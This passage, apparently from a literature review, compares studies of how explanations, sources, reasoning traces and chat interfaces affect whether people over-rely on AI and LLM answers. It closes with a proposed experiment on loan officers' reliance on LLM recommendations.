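They tested this online with 316 people, who each saw either SHAP weights or ICE charts. One group got only the explanation and a short description. Another talked to a version of the system that stopped after the third step, and a third group used the full system. Everyone then answered, without help, ten questions about new applicants. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

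| Recognised that the explanation couldn't answer | SHAP weights | ICE charts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full system | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The improvement seems real, because people did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points with the full system compared with the explanation alone. If they had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on those questions.

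This is good evidence that conversation can correct misreadings, but the experiment did not test decisions. It also had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so the evidence that ordinary conversation is insufficient comes only from the nine interviews. The problem seems common. By an LLM's count, 77.5% of the questions participants typed couldn't be answered from the explanation on the screen.

### Explanations attached to an LLM's answers

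The experiments above mostly use an LLM to explain another model, or compare an LLM with other tools that explain models. When an LLM answers a question itself, its explanation usually gives reasons why the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by researchers at Princeton and Microsoft, examines how such reasons affect users.

In a first study, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Nine of them believed its explanations were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about LLMs, rejected this idea.

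The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people and a fictitious LLM called Theta. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answers were right half the time. It gave some answers alone and others with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Wanted to ask a follow-up after a wrong answer |
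|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explaining a wrong answer also more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask anything further (last column). In a conversational system, a convincing first reply may therefore end the conversation before the user discovers the mistake.

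Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. But the contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so part of the difference may be because those questions were easier.

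Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When the answer was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they did not. The links may not account for all of the difference, because careful people may be more likely to open them. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's citations.

The best format again depends on how often the LLM is right. At these acceptance rates, showing sources alone leads to more correct decisions than showing sources with an explanation only if the LLM is right less than about 57% of the time. Current models do better than that on most factual questions. Dropping the explanation would reduce over-reliance but also make people reject more correct answers.

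### Reasoning traces and logic problems

Palod and colleagues also tested chains of thought in their experiment on two-sided arguments. People who saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning accepted 75.0% of its right answers, about 15 percentage points more than people who saw only the answers. They accepted 54.0% of its wrong answers, almost the same share as people who saw only the answers.

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the full reasoning, although their discussion says that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased it. They suggest that people who saw only an answer lacked the knowledge to judge it. The groups were small, so the size and direction of these differences are uncertain.

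Participants' ratings of helpfulness fit the idea of an illusion better, since a sense of having understood the AI was linked more to accepting its answers than to judging them correctly. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't.

Cohen and colleagues found the strongest benefit from LLM explanations. Besides the visual puzzles, they used questions that ask people to analyse short arguments, taken from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty university students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose difficult questions, on which ChatGPT-5 was right 60% of the time.

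| What students saw | Correct overall | Accepted right answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the LLM's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with the LLM's explanations did better than the AI alone, and the gain in overall accuracy was significant. The evidence on whether they overcame the AI's mistakes is less reliable, because the paper reports the same test statistic for that measure as for overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably an error. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of these questions the students could have answered alone.

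The same researchers found no such benefit in a separate experiment with 100 students and visual puzzles. Students solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% when they saw the AI's answer, regardless of what accompanied it. When the AI was wrong, students who saw LLM explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities, but this difference wasn't significant.

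### What could explain the conflicting results

The experiments differ in what they asked people to do and in how they defined success.

| Experiment | People | Task | Could people be right without the AI? | Measured outcomes | Self-reported outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 306 | Judge loans with an AI that is right 70% of the time | Yes, but probably less often than the AI | Accuracy, RAIR, RSR, match with SHAP's top features | Understanding, usefulness, trust |
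| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 | Predict bicycle rentals with a flawed model | Yes, partly from everyday knowledge | Prediction error, knowledge of the model and its errors | None reported yet |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60 | Choose the best of three classifiers | No AI recommendation to follow | Right choices | Understanding, usefulness, trust |
| *Explanation Navigator* | 316 | Say what an explanation can show | No AI recommendation to follow | Correct answers | Ease, detail, usefulness of the chat |
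| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | 308 | Answer factual questions with an LLM that is right half the time | Seldom, since pilot participants scored below 50% on every question | Accuracy, agreement, clicks on sources | Confidence, quality of the reply |
| Palod and colleagues | 125 | Judge exam answers, half of them wrong | Seldom | Acceptance of right and wrong answers | Confidence, helpfulness, trust |
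| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions | 80 | Answer with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Not tested | Accuracy, recovery from AI errors | Understanding, clarity, trust |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles | 100 | The same, with puzzles | About a quarter of the time | The same | The same |

Findings on conversational explanations may conflict largely because the studies measured different outcomes. EMCEE and *Explanation Navigator* improved people's ability to read explanations, but neither experiment gave people bad advice to resist. TalkToModel's users also did well at answering questions about a classifier, which is a similar skill. He and colleagues instead measured decisions people made with an AI that was sometimes wrong. These results are compatible, since a loan officer could learn to read a SHAP chart correctly and still accept a bad recommendation because the chart seems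 to support it.

The studies also compared chat with different alternatives. Kruschel and colleagues based their fixed answers on questions people had asked in an earlier trial, so both groups could get much the same information. In the EMCEE experiment, people who studied alone had nowhere to look up what a colour meant. EMCEE's advantage may therefore come from the information it supplied, and a good page of questions and answers might have worked as well. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts.

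Whether people can check an explanation probably matters too. Readers can compare each step of a logic explanation with the argument on the page, but they can't look up whether a loan applicant will repay. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Sources fit it too, because they gave people something to check outside the LLM's reply. But Cohen and colleagues changed more than one thing between their two tasks, including the AI models and the quality of the explanations, so comparing the tasks can't establish the cause.

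Warnings and feedback may have protected people in the bicycle study. Kruschel and colleagues told participants that the model was imperfect and showed them its errors in practice, which gave them good reason to look for mistakes whether or not they could chat. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants never learned whether Theta had been right.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to question an LLM freely about its own answers and then measured whether they made better decisions. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up that could be adapted to do this. People worked on three kinds of task with a chatbot and a search engine. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies and measured over-reliance by how far those errors influenced the work people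 submitted.

A bank could combine this method with RAIR and RSR. Loan officers would record a first choice and then see an LLM's recommendation alone, with a fixed explanation, or with a chat offering the same facts. Some recommendations would rest on planted errors that officers could find in the file, and others on judgements they couldn't check. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 50% to 40%, the bank would need about 390 cases per group in which the officer was right at first and the LLM was wrong. If each officer met two such cases, each group would need at least 195 officers, over three times as many people as in each of He and colleagues' groups.
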